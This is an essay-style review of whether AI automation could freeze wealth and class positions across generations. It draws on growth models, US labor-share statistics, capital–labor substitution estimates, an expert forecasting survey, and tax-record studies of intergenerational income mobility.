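
In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than...*, Alexander restates Laine's argument that equal returns are plausible if the best investment adviser is an AI that anyone can consult. Everyone would then get the same advice and earn the same return, so the ranking of fortunes on the day AI takes over would be permanent.

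People who get equally good advice may still take different risks, however. Trammell and Patel address this with the Kelly rule, a formula for the bets that maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. If a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the Kelly investor stakes 20% of her wealth each time and, after 100 rounds, typically has 7.5 times what she started with. Someone who stakes 5% typically has 2.4 times her starting wealth, and someone who stakes 50% typically has 3% of it. If people save equally and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly like the Kelly investor almost surely end up owning nearly everything, given enough time.

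Even on Trammell and Patel's account, the initial ranking of families by wealth can change. A family with a thousandth of another's wealth would overtake it in about 690 years if its fortune grew one percentage point a year faster. But a family that starts with no wealth can't catch up this way. Rich families also usually earn higher returns, because they can pay for better management and invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel allow that AI could narrow this gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings, but they don't expect the gap to close.

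New founders are the other big source of movement at the top. When a start-up takes business from old firms, much of the gain goes to its founder and early staff, who may have had little before. Trammell and Patel argue that this movement will end when software that somebody owns replaces human entrepreneurs.

*The DNA of Enterprise* (Yang, Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses British data on genes, careers and family background to build a model in which talent for business passes imperfectly from parent to child. In the model, about 28% of the moves from worker families into entrepreneurship come from genetic differences, partly because the children of workers sometimes inherit more favorable genes than their parents did. If parents stopped passing on genes for these traits, wealth at the top 0.1% would fall from about 270 times that of the bottom 90% to about 20 times. These figures depend heavily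 on how well genetic scores for education and risk tolerance stand in for business ability, which is doubtful. But if they're even roughly right, talent does a lot to build the largest fortunes today, and unlike shares in an AI company, talent drifts back toward the average from one generation to the next.

It is harder for automation to stop heirs from spending a fortune, but an ancestor can restrict them in advance. Family trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants while limiting how quickly they can spend it. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished a stronger device, the fee tail, which legally kept land in the family. Trammell and Patel expect trusts to spread, since a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Charitable foundations could grow the same way. American law requires them to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but this would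 hardly slow their growth if returns were many times that.

Longer lives would also keep wealth with its owners for longer. If people have children at 30 and die at 85, their heirs inherit at 55. If they die at 150, their heirs inherit at 120, long after the heirs' own children have grown up. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital*, if nobody dies, there are no inheritances. The class structure would then be permanent but not hereditary, because the original owners would still be alive.

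### Luck, ruin and the return gap

Real fortunes also rise and fall by chance, and "random-growth" models are built around that. In the models of Jess Benhabib, Alberto Bisin and Shenghao Zhu, returns on wealth vary from household to household. A few families get a long run of good returns, and because gains compound, they end up with enormous fortunes.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, use a simple version to study automation. Each household's wealth grows steadily until a "dissipation shock" wipes it out, which could stand for a reckless heir or a parent who leaves nothing. In the long run, the return on wealth r exceeds the rate ρ at which people discount the future by

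r − ρ = d × c × α

Here d is the yearly chance of ruin, c measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. If d is 3% and c is 2, the return gap is 1.2 percentage points when capital's share is 0.2 and 3.6 points when it is 0.6. Automation raises α, which widens the gap and makes surviving fortunes grow faster. Wages can stagnate or fall because some of the gain from automation goes into higher returns.

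A surviving fortune grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/c a year, which equals d × α. To reach X times its original size, it has to survive for ln(X)/(dα) years, and the chance of that is X^(−1/α). Because d cancels out, inequality at the top depends only on capital's share, α. The wealth needed to enter the top 0.1% is 1.6 times that needed to enter the top 1% when α is 0.2, and 4 times when α is 0.6.

Mobility depends only on d, the yearly chance of ruin. At 3%, the average fortune lasts 33 years, and at 0.3% it lasts 333 years. Inequality at the top in any single year would be the same in both societies. Moll and colleagues note that if ruin never happened, their model could not predict the distribution of wealth, because any starting distribution would persist. Automation by itself increases inequality, but only a fall in the rate of ruin stops people from changing places in the distribution.

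Their evidence concerns the first of these. They estimate that the return gap has risen by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points since 1980, and that automating routine jobs could account for about three quarters of the rise in inequality among top American incomes. They chose the dissipation shocks partly for convenience, so the model can't be used to judge whether AI would make ruin rarer.

### The country a child is born in

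People inherit a country as well as a family. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and methods and employ underused workers to use them. If a country with a tenth of the income per person of rich countries grows two percentage points a year faster than they do, it catches up in about 115 years. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that this catching up ends when machines don't need workers. Countries' incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they already had.

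Oil states might do better, since data centers need energy. But natural resources bring in only a small part of world income, and foreigners own a good part of what poor countries have, about half in South Africa. A country whose citizens own few machines would also have little to tax, so a child born there would miss out on the stipend that a child in a richer country might get. Today that child can at least try to move to where wages are higher, but this route might narrow too if employers no longer need foreign workers and so have no reason to lobby for their visas. For most of the world's people, these limits could matter more than what happens to dynasties in California, but they get much less attention.

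### Spendthrifts, large families and bad luck

Family fortunes have tended not to last, but in an economy without wages their loss would not let other families rise. In Moll and colleagues' model, a ruined household starts again with its wages, which it could not do if it had none. Suppose one owning family in ten loses everything in each generation. After seven generations, fewer than half would still be owners, but nobody would have moved up to replace the rest, and the remaining owners would have bought what the others sold. Trammell and Patel make the same point about heirs who spend heavily, whose spending would still cause downward mobility but no matching upward mobility.

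People could still build fortunes if the state gave them something to save. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 and early returns of a thousand times a year. Someone who invests half the stipend has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a neighbor who spent it all still has $50,000. Anyone born after returns came down would have no such chance. Alexander concludes that the more important gap might be between those who were around at the start and everyone who came later. The returns are invented, but the mechanism would work with smaller ones.

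Alexander is less convinced that large families would break up fortunes. In the textbook case, a tycoon's fortune is divided among four children, then sixteen grandchildren, until the descendants are middle class, assuming they all marry people with no wealth. He thinks very high returns would outpace this division, and that even if some plutocrats used artificial wombs to have thousands of children, others wouldn't. I think the argument about returns is wrong about relative position. If everyone's wealth grows a thousandfold, a family that split its fortune four ways is still behind one that split an equal fortune in two. The point about other plutocrats is stronger. Large families would change who the owners are and spread ownership among more of them, without letting anyone else in.

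Becker and Tomes observe that even in a rigid caste society, many families at the top and bottom would change places over the generations unless inequality kept growing. If the persistence of wealth from one generation to the next is 0.8, new luck must account for 36% of the variation in wealth in each generation to keep the gaps from shrinking, which is enough to move many families up or down. At a persistence of 0.99, luck accounts for only 2%.

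If chance multiplies or divides each fortune and nothing pulls fortunes back together, the gaps between them grow and luck affects families' ranking less and less. Suppose luck typically doubles or halves a fortune in each generation, and fortunes at the start typically differ from the median by a factor of four or five. The correlation between the logarithms of parents' and children's wealth then rises from 0.89 to 0.97 over ten generations. By then, luck that doubles a family's fortune doesn't move it past the family above.

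### Would ownership itself survive?

All of these models assume that a share certificate from 2030 will still be worth something in 2130. Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions ("This is basic math"), but he lists three more that they leave unstated: humans continue to own most of the capital, they can still make sensible decisions among minds far better than theirs, and the law respects private property on any scale. He finds this combination absurd. He argues that if AIs are allowed to own property, the ones that invest best will end up with most of it. If they aren't, he doubts that an economy made up largely of AIs could function.

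Fernando Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* makes a more political argument. Governments today have a practical reason to leave owners alone, because people won't build companies if the state is going to take them. Machines would keep running the same factories after an expropriation, so private shareholders would contribute nothing the state needs, and they would have no army. Borretti expects a government at war to seize the factories, and governments to then hand their own decisions to AI because human officials are too slow. In his view, people who buy shares in an AI company to escape the underclass are joining a class of owners that won't last.

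Borretti admits that the main question is whether the rich already control the state, and simply asserts that they don't control it enough. Trammell and Patel, by contrast, worry that the rich will shape policy in their favor and that a robot army would make revolt hopeless. Neither side offers much evidence, and it's hard to see what would count as evidence beforehand. Alexander thinks voters would quite likely tax immortal, idle plutocrats more heavily than they tax useful ones, enough to make fortunes converge over time.

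These objections cast doubt on the link between a family's property and its children's place, but they give much less reason to expect mobility. In Borretti's scenario, where factories are seized, nearly everyone lives on welfare, with no established way to rise through talent. People move up only when someone near the top happens to notice a bright young person and promotes them.

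## National statistics and expert forecasts

In the previous section's calculation, most of the loss of mobility occurs as capital's share of income rises from 0.3 to 0.6. By one official measure, the United States is already more than halfway through that rise. By another, capital's share hardly changed between 1948 and the early 2010s. The two measures count different things, and the gap between them is as large as the changes in capital's share that people are debating.

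### Where the labor share stands

The usual US figure for labor's share of income comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofits and owner-occupied housing. In the series that Phillips (2026) charts in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960. It stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall only in 2001, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It was still 63.9% in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor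 share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

That is a fall of eleven points in 26 years. Most of it happened before anyone used a large language model at work, and most families still live on wages.

A second measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (all the income earned in producing a country's output), fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of this income. The other 50.4% doesn't all go to capital, because it includes everything the self-employed earn, sales taxes, and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. News reports often call the Bureau's 52.8% a share of GDP or national income, which makes the two numbers look more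 comparable than they are.

### What else is in the number

A plumber who owns her van and her firm and makes $90,000 a year earns some of that from her work and some as a return on the van, but nobody observes the split. To estimate it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the decline in the published labor share up to then to this method, which understates what the self-employed earn from work.

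Owners of larger private firms also take some of their pay as profit, because American tax rules often make that cheaper than taking a salary. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) linked 11 million firms to their owners in tax data and found that profits fell by three quarters when an owner retired or died early. A good part of what looks like capital income at the top is therefore pay for owners' work, which their children can't inherit.

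Depreciation matters more for measuring workers' share of income as AI spreads. Suppose firms produce $100 of output, pay workers $55, and lose $15 to wear and obsolescence. Workers get 55% of output, but about 65% of the $85 left to spend or save. If short-lived AI chips raise depreciation to $18, workers' pay can fall to $53 and still be about 65% of what is left. Workers' share of output, the headline figure, has then dropped two points, but owners are no better off relative to workers.

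This correction matters. A labor share of 53% before depreciation leaves 47% for capital. With wealth persistence at 0.8, the last section's formula then gives a persistence of 0.69 for total income. A capital share of 35%, measured after depreciation, gives 0.60, and the old capital share of 30% gave 0.56.

*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) measured capital's share of income after depreciation in large rich economies from 1948 on. The share fell until the 1970s, then rose to somewhat above its starting level. Housing accounted for the whole long-run increase, while in the rest of the economy the fall and the rise roughly cancelled out. At that point, the long-run data therefore gave little sign that machines were replacing workers, and pointed instead to homes and the land under them becoming expensive. That still puts the children of renters at a disadvantage,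 because parents can leave a house to their children as easily as shares.

Part of the fall in labor's share of income may reflect rising markups, the gap between what a firm charges and what one more unit costs it to make. *The Rise of Market Power* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average American markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in the mid-2010s. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) estimated the return investors would need to justify the capital that firms use, and found that this share of income had fallen alongside labor's while the share going to pure profit had risen. If that is right, some of workers' loss went to firms that face little competition, and that part of the loss is weak evidence of how easily machines replace people. Heirs to such firms would benefit either way, but the distinction may matter to governments, which could use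 competition law to reduce these profits.

Crosby reports that American corporate profits grew by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $74.4 billion in the first. The AI boom probably explains some of this increase, but one quarter's rise isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from that of markups, the business cycle or other factors.

Comparisons with other rich countries make technology a less likely cause of the fall in labor's share of income in the United States. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that labor's share of corporate income had dropped by about five points worldwide since the early 1980s. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, noticed that the corporate sector in many countries' accounts includes housing and some self-employed people, while the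 American one doesn't. After they adjusted for this difference, labor's share fell in the United States and Canada but stayed roughly stable in the other major rich economies. German and French firms buy much the same machines as American ones, so the difference suggests American causes, such as weaker unions or more dominant firms. AI could still change this pattern, but the comparison would be harder to interpret because the companies selling AI to Europe are mostly American and their profits appear in American accounts.

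### Do machines still need workers?

In the growth models, owners gain from adding machines only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1. Most economists who have estimated it get a lower number. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run value for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87.

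In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, for manufacturing. They compare plants in high-wage and low-wage places to see how much more machinery a plant uses when workers cost more, and find that substitution within a plant is fairly weak. But when wages rise, plants that rely on many workers have to raise their prices, and some of their customers move to plants that rely on machines. Including this shift gives a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for the sector as a whole, slightly lower than in 1970.

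If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.6, a tenfold rise in capital per worker would cut capital's share of income from a third to about 10%. American manufacturers added capital, but labor's share fell anyway. Oberfield and Raval conclude that capital accumulation can't explain the decline, and that technology must have shifted against labor.

Karabarbounis and Neiman are the best-known dissenters. They compared countries and found that labor's share fell further where the price of investment goods had fallen faster, which implies a σ of about 1.25. Much of the disagreement is over whether comparisons between countries can support this estimate, given how differently countries compile their national accounts.

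*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats AI as a separate input to production. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate how much a chip's speed, memory and power draw add to its price, and use this to calculate that the price of a given amount of computing fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. The stock of AI hardware, adjusted for quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. They then fit a model that combines AI with a bundle of skilled labor and ordinary equipment. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and that bundle is about 0.89, so AI and skilled workers are mild complements.

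Here is what that number implies if AI hardware grows tenfold and nothing else about production changes:

| Elasticity between AI and the skilled bundle | AI's income relative to the bundle's |
|---|---|
| 0.89 (Luduvice and Pinheiro) | falls by a quarter |
| 1.25 | rises by 58% |
| 2 | triples |

The condition that "nothing else about production changes" is a problem because automation changes what machines can do, while an elasticity describes how firms choose among the machines already on sale. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, a change in what AI can do would appear as a change in AI's weight in production, which they put at about 2.4%. When they double that weight, output falls by about 1.9%, because production then depends more on an input that is very scarce in the model economy. Halving the price of AI raises output by about 1%. These results are sensible for AI as a scarce tool,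 but we can learn little from them about an AI that could do a worker's whole job.

Korinek and Suh's simulations showed that a σ below 1 does not rule out full automation. An economist who estimated σ from the early years of one simulation would get a number below 1 and might reasonably conclude that workers were safe. Luduvice and Pinheiro's chip data also stop in 2024, before AI agents could do long stretches of office work alone. The weight seems to be a better early warning than σ.

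### Who owns the capital

The richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023, up from 62.7% in 1985 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

Stock ownership is even more unequal. In 2025, the richest 1% of households owned about half of all stocks and mutual funds, and the bottom half owned about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. So when rising stock prices add $100 to American household wealth, roughly $50 goes to the top 1% and $1 to the bottom half.

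Housing is the largest asset of the bottom half by wealth, making up about half of their assets before debts. A house is a poor hedge against AI because its price depends on what buyers can pay, which in most towns depends on local wages. A family whose pay and home value both fall when employers automate still owes the same mortgage, so it is more exposed than its wealth suggests.

Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of their essay on the end of upward mobility, add that 60% of American families have negligible income from capital, compared with 79% in Spain, 93% in Colombia and 96% in Peru. Americans hold capital more widely than most people do, but the typical American family still gets almost no income from it.

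Trammell and Patel point to the growth of privately held firms, which narrows access further because ordinary savers mostly buy public companies through pension and index funds. Anthropic stayed private while its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a founder's 2% stake would have grown from $1.2 billion to $7.6 billion in those eleven months. People with index funds shared in that growth only indirectly, through public companies that held stakes in Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google.

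Many of the people who made these AI fortunes were salaried researchers and engineers a few years earlier. At the top of the distribution, AI has so far produced a burst of upward mobility as well as greater concentration of wealth. We won't know until the 2050s whether the founders' children keep their places there.

### The same people on both ladders

The calculations in the last section treated earnings and wealth as independent, but they are related. Milanović measures the overlap by counting the people who are in the top tenth both by income from work and by income from capital. He calls them "homoploutic", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". If the two kinds of income were unrelated, about 1% of people would be in both groups. In the United States about 3% are, or roughly 30% of the richest tenth by total income.

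Milanović (2025) finds that the share of the richest tenth of Americans who are homoploutic, with high incomes from both work and capital, rose from about a fifth in the 1980s to almost a third. The rise appears in a household survey, a wealth survey, and data that combine tax records with national accounts. With the economist Yonatan Berman, he estimates that this overlap alone explains about 20% of the rise in American income inequality since 1980, more than the rise in the capital share does. The homoploutic share is almost as high in Italy as in the United States, 16% in Japan and South Korea, and 8% in Brazil and Mexico, where the rich mostly live off property. In China it was 32% in 2013.

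He thinks the elite will be "fully formed and impregnable" when 80% or 90% of the richest tenth is homoploutic. At the pace of the last four decades, that would take well over a century.

Having income from both work and capital protects a family, which can live on its salaries when the market crashes and on its investments when someone loses a job. Milanović can't tell whether these people inherited their capital or saved it from high pay, because that would take data that follow the same people for decades. This is the most important missing fact for the question of a hereditary class, since a software engineer who built up her capital from savings is evidence of mobility, while an heir who also became a surgeon suggests that advantage is passed down.

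AI threatens the salaries of the homoploutic, the people who hold the best jobs and also receive much of the financial income. Milanović and Gilman expect this overlap, which has lasted forty years, to end one way or another. By their figures, the homoploutic receive about $20,500 a year each from capital, or $82,000 for a family of four, which is about the total income of the median American household in 2023. If professional salaries vanished, such a family would drop to the middle of today's distribution but remain far ahead of the 60% who receive almost nothing from capital. The top 1% of capital owners, who receive almost $100,000 each from capital, would lose much less of their standing. Professionals would then be a separate class between the largest capital owners and everyone below.

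An earlier post by Milanović, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, is more hopeful about this group's prospects, though not about other people's. He imagines four classes: people whom no employer needs, service workers at risk of joining them, the homoploutic, and perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich owners. The homoploutic might grow in number, because high pay today lets them buy shares in the most profitable companies before that pay disappears. This depends on how long they have to invest, since a lawyer of 50 has had decades to turn salary into shares and a colleague of 25 hasn't.

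The same post argues that AI would make a lot of existing capital worthless, as it does with skills, and that people who owned the wrong companies would become poor. Fortunes would then change hands even as capital's total share rose, which would work against a freeze. This is hard to reconcile with Trammell and Patel's picture of an owner class in which everyone invests about equally well. The difference probably depends on how long the disruption lasts, since owners could face ruin during the transition but be very secure after it.

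*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, finds a similar split between pay and wealth using a different method. It combines household data with a model in which AI can take over tasks or make workers better at them. Earlier automation hit factory and clerical workers hardest and widened both wage and wealth gaps. AI reaches further into well-paid work, so it could narrow wage gaps, although it also complements many high earners and may raise their productivity. But the well paid also own more capital, and the returns on capital rise. The wealth gap widens most when firms can choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive workers saves the most money, which leads firms to adopt more AI.

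Smaller wage gaps would lower inequality on their own, but they would also make income more persistent across generations. In the last section's formula, with a capital share of 0.3, persistence of total income rises from 0.56 to 0.61 when the spread of earnings shrinks from 0.8 to 0.7 times the average and the spread of wealth widens from 1.5 to 1.7 times. Persistence rises because more of the difference between families then comes from wealth, which parents can hand over directly.

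### What forecasters expect

The most careful survey of expert opinion on these questions is by Karger and colleagues and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covers 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on it. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished, and just two of the 69 economists came from the survey's list of well-known names. The economists who answered were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little.

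Everyone forecast the same quantities four times: once as they actually expected things to go, and once each assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave it a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts were:

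| | Latest when asked | 2030, as expected | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, as expected | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth's share of wealth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Under rapid progress, the economists expect the typical household to have about a quarter more real income in 2050 and the bottom 90% to hold a fifth of the wealth instead of almost three tenths. The richest 10% would then hold 80%, a share they last held in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarizes the same survey. AI experts and the public also forecast 80%, while superforecasters forecast 75%.

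The fall in participation is also large, but a good part of it comes from ordinary population aging. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of it to AI, or around 10 million jobs, by comparing the slow and rapid scenarios. The economists were very unsure of this number. Pooling their individual ranges gives roughly a one in seven chance that participation in 2050 falls below 45% under rapid progress.

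These forecasts are about how unequal the country will be, and none of the main questions is about whether families will move up or down relative to one another. Still, a median economist who expects AI to beat people at most tasks by 2030 and 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 doesn't accept Laine's premise that workers will have nothing left to sell. Most of the disagreement among the economists was about how very capable AI would affect the economy rather than whether it would arrive.

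AI progress since the survey closed is evidence about which scenario will arrive. The "slow" scenario for 2030 had AI handling half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and AI agents in late 2026 often finish tasks of that length or longer. In mathematics, progress looks more like the rapid scenario. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by one of its models that month, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that most had needed only a single prompt. The 14% now looks too low for mental work, which is a reason to give the rapid columns of the table more weight than the economists did.

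For physical work, the "moderate" scenario includes robotaxis that can drive anywhere people can. But in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides across the country, Fortune reported.

The economists' premise that AI would spread slowly through the economy is harder to check. The labor share in the table starts close to the Bureau's nonfarm business figure. If they are the same series, the mid-2026 share of 52.8% is already below the economists' forecast for 2030 and near their 2030 forecast under rapid AI. One quarter is thin evidence, since the Bureau revises these numbers and profits swing from quarter to quarter. A few more years at that level would be stronger evidence.

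The economists' weakest assumption may be the order in which AI reaches different jobs. Even under rapid progress, they expected white-collar work to keep about a fifth of the labor force until 2050, while blue-collar work shrank from about 13% to 8%. So far AI has advanced fastest at desk work. If that continues, it will reach law, finance and software well before plumbing. Law, finance and software are also the careers that have given children without property the best chance of earning enough to buy some.

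## Records of parents' and children's incomes

Children without property have mostly moved up by finding better-paid work than their parents had. Tax and census records go back far enough to show how often that happens and how much it depends on family background.

### Linking parents to children

The best-known American figures come from tax returns, on which parents list the children they support. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2014), in *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?*, used those lists to find the parents of about 95% of American citizens born between 1980 and 1991. For the ten million born in 1980–1982, they averaged the parents' family income over 1996–2000 and the children's over 2011 and 2012, when the children were about 30. They ranked each generation separately by income.

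The rank-rank slope was 0.34. On average, children of parents at the 90th income percentile reached the 64th, and children of parents at the 10th reached the 36th. If parents' and children's ranks were unrelated, both groups would average the 50th percentile, and if every child kept their parents' rank, they would stay at the 90th and 10th. In Denmark and Canada the slope is about 0.18, so the same two groups average roughly the 57th and 43rd percentiles.

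These figures stand in for lifetime income, which no record contains. If a quarter of the variation in parents' yearly incomes came from temporary luck, such as a bonus or a spell off work, a true elasticity of 0.5 would be measured as 0.375 in a single year's data. Averaging parents' incomes over five years would raise the estimate to 0.47, provided one year's luck didn't carry over into the next.

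Measuring people's incomes when they are too young also tends to make families look more mobile than they are, because a surgeon still in training at 28 can earn less than an electrician. *Identification and Estimation of Intergenerational Income Mobility Measures* (2026) warns that studies correct such errors one at a time, each in its own way, and end up estimating different quantities. Chetty and colleagues found that their estimates stabilized once children reached 30, and that including more years of parents' income changed them little.

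In the top 1% of families, the parents averaged $1.4 million a year and the children, at thirty, averaged $114,000. Many of those children won't inherit until their fifties or later, so the slope probably leaves out most of the income they will ever get from family property. Taxable income also excludes gains on unsold shares, so an heir with a small salary and $50 million in a company that pays no dividends could rank below a schoolteacher.

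The tax data start in 1996, and because children begin leaving home at 17, researchers can rarely find the parents of anyone born before 1980. Surveys go back further, but they lose families who drop out and include few very rich people.

Another weakness of the intergenerational elasticity is that it uses the logarithm of income, which is undefined for people with no income. About 17% of children from the poorest families had no income, compared with 3% from the richest. Leaving them out gives an elasticity of 0.34, counting them as earning $1,000 a year gives 0.41, and counting them as earning $1 gives 0.62. Chetty and colleagues therefore prefer to use income ranks.

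### Earning more than one's parents

Absolute mobility has fallen much further than relative mobility. Chetty, Grusky and colleagues (2017), in *The fading American dream*, estimate that 92% of Americans born in 1940 had a higher real family income at 30 than their parents had at about that age. For those born in 1984, the figure was 50%. The fall was smaller for children of poor families than for children of middle-income families. Among children of parents at the 10th percentile of income, the share fell from 94% for those born in 1940 to 70% for those born in 1980. Among children of median-income parents, it fell from 93% to 45%.

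No records match children born in 1940 to their parents, and censuses and surveys showed the researchers only how incomes were spread within each generation. They assumed that income ranks passed from parent to child as they did for people born in the early 1980s, then had a computer search every other plausible pattern. For 1940, the share of children who out-earned their parents always lay between 84% and 98%, because incomes had grown so much that who a child's parents were made little difference to the result. For 1984, the same search allows anything from 14% to 88%, so the estimate for that year depends on the linked tax records.

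Unequal growth explains more of the decline in the share of children who out-earn their parents than slower growth does. If people born in 1980 had grown up with the faster growth of the 1940 generation, but with income divided as it was in 2010, 62% would have out-earned their parents. If growth had stayed at its actual rate but been divided as it was for the 1940 generation, 80% would have. With income divided as it is today, the economy would need to grow by more than 6% a year for children to out-earn their parents as often as the 1940 generation did.

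Korinek and Suh's simulated economy grows by about 19% a year after full automation, which easily passes that mark. But nearly all income then goes to owners, so whether the children of people without property out-earned their parents would depend on what the state paid them.

### Are unequal countries less mobile?

In 2013, the economist Miles Corak published the best-known version of the Great Gatsby curve, which shows less mobility between generations in countries with more income inequality. Nybom and colleagues find a weaker relationship when they estimate mobility the same way in every country. Few countries have records linking parents' and children's incomes, so they predict fathers' earnings from information such as education and occupation.

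Such predictions have their own bias. Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, tested them on Swedish registers, which also record actual incomes. Predicting incomes from occupation gave persistence 25% higher than the direct figure, and predicting them from region of residence gave twice the direct figure. Parents pass on occupation and place more reliably than luck, so predictions based only on those make income look more persistent across generations than it is.

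Whether inequality causes low mobility is harder to settle. Part of the link is arithmetic, because the elasticity equals the correlation between parents' and children's log incomes multiplied by the ratio of the children's income spread to the parents'. If the correlation is 0.4 and the spread grows by a quarter between the generations, the elasticity is 0.5 instead of 0.4, even though families are no more likely to keep their places in the income ranking. Inequality and low mobility can also share a cause, since higher pay for skill widens pay gaps and, in Solon's formula, raises the elasticity.

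Comparing places within one country removes most differences in method. In American tax data, a child from the poorest fifth of families has a 4.4% chance of reaching the richest fifth if she grows up in Charlotte and 12.9% if she grows up in San Jose. Areas with higher Gini coefficients have less mobility, but they also differ in segregation, schools and family structure, and Chetty and colleagues warn against treating any of these as a cause. Across states, the sociologist Deirdre Bloome found little relationship between inequality and mobility, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024).

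The income share of the top 1% has little correlation with mobility, either across American areas or across countries. This is the most relevant detail for AI, because many forecasts of AI inequality involve that kind of concentration. On this evidence, enormous incomes at the top need not stop the other 99% from changing places among themselves. But the top 1% could still be closed to newcomers, and that would hardly change the slope relating children's incomes to their parents' across the whole population.

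### Trends behind a stable average

American incomes have grown much more unequal since the 1970s, but the link between parents' and children's income ranks stayed about the same for people born between 1971 and 1984, according to research that Chetty and colleagues rely on in the absolute-mobility study. Mobility may have dropped earlier. In *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026) use a long-running family survey and find that mobility fell substantially between Americans born in the 1950s and those born in the 1960s.

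More recent averages combine changes that partly cancel out. *Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2026) compares Americans born between 1978 and 1992. Among white children, earnings rose for those from high-income families and fell for those from low-income families, widening the gap between them by 30%. Black children's earnings rose at every level of parental income, and the gap between white and Black children from low-income families shrank by 30%.

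*Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality* (Wodtke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split by occupational class among Americans born between 1945 and 1990. Surveys rarely follow one family for four generations, so the team builds "synthetic dynasties". They estimate the chance that a child from each class ends up in each other class, then apply the same odds to the grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

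A made-up example with two classes shows what the method measures. Suppose that in each generation, 60% of upper-class children stay in the upper class and 20% of lower-class children move up. Children of upper-class parents are then 40 percentage points more likely to be upper class than children of lower-class parents. The gap falls to 16 points for grandchildren and 6 for great-grandchildren. If the rates are 70% and 10% instead, the gaps are 60, 36 and 22 points.

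The team finds little overall change in mobility between people born in 1945 and those born in 1990. But children from the upper and lower classes have become more likely to stay in them, and the influence of their origins takes longer to fade, while the opposite has happened in the middle class. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) attributes the steady average to two offsetting changes. The shift from factory work to professional and service jobs, which used to lift many children automatically, has slowed, while competition for existing positions has moved more people around.

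The trends for separate classes are less certain than the average. The data come from the General Social Survey, whose samples Hout (2015) judged too small to give usefully precise mobility estimates. Pooling people born over 45 years improves precision, but splitting them by class and period loses much of that improvement.

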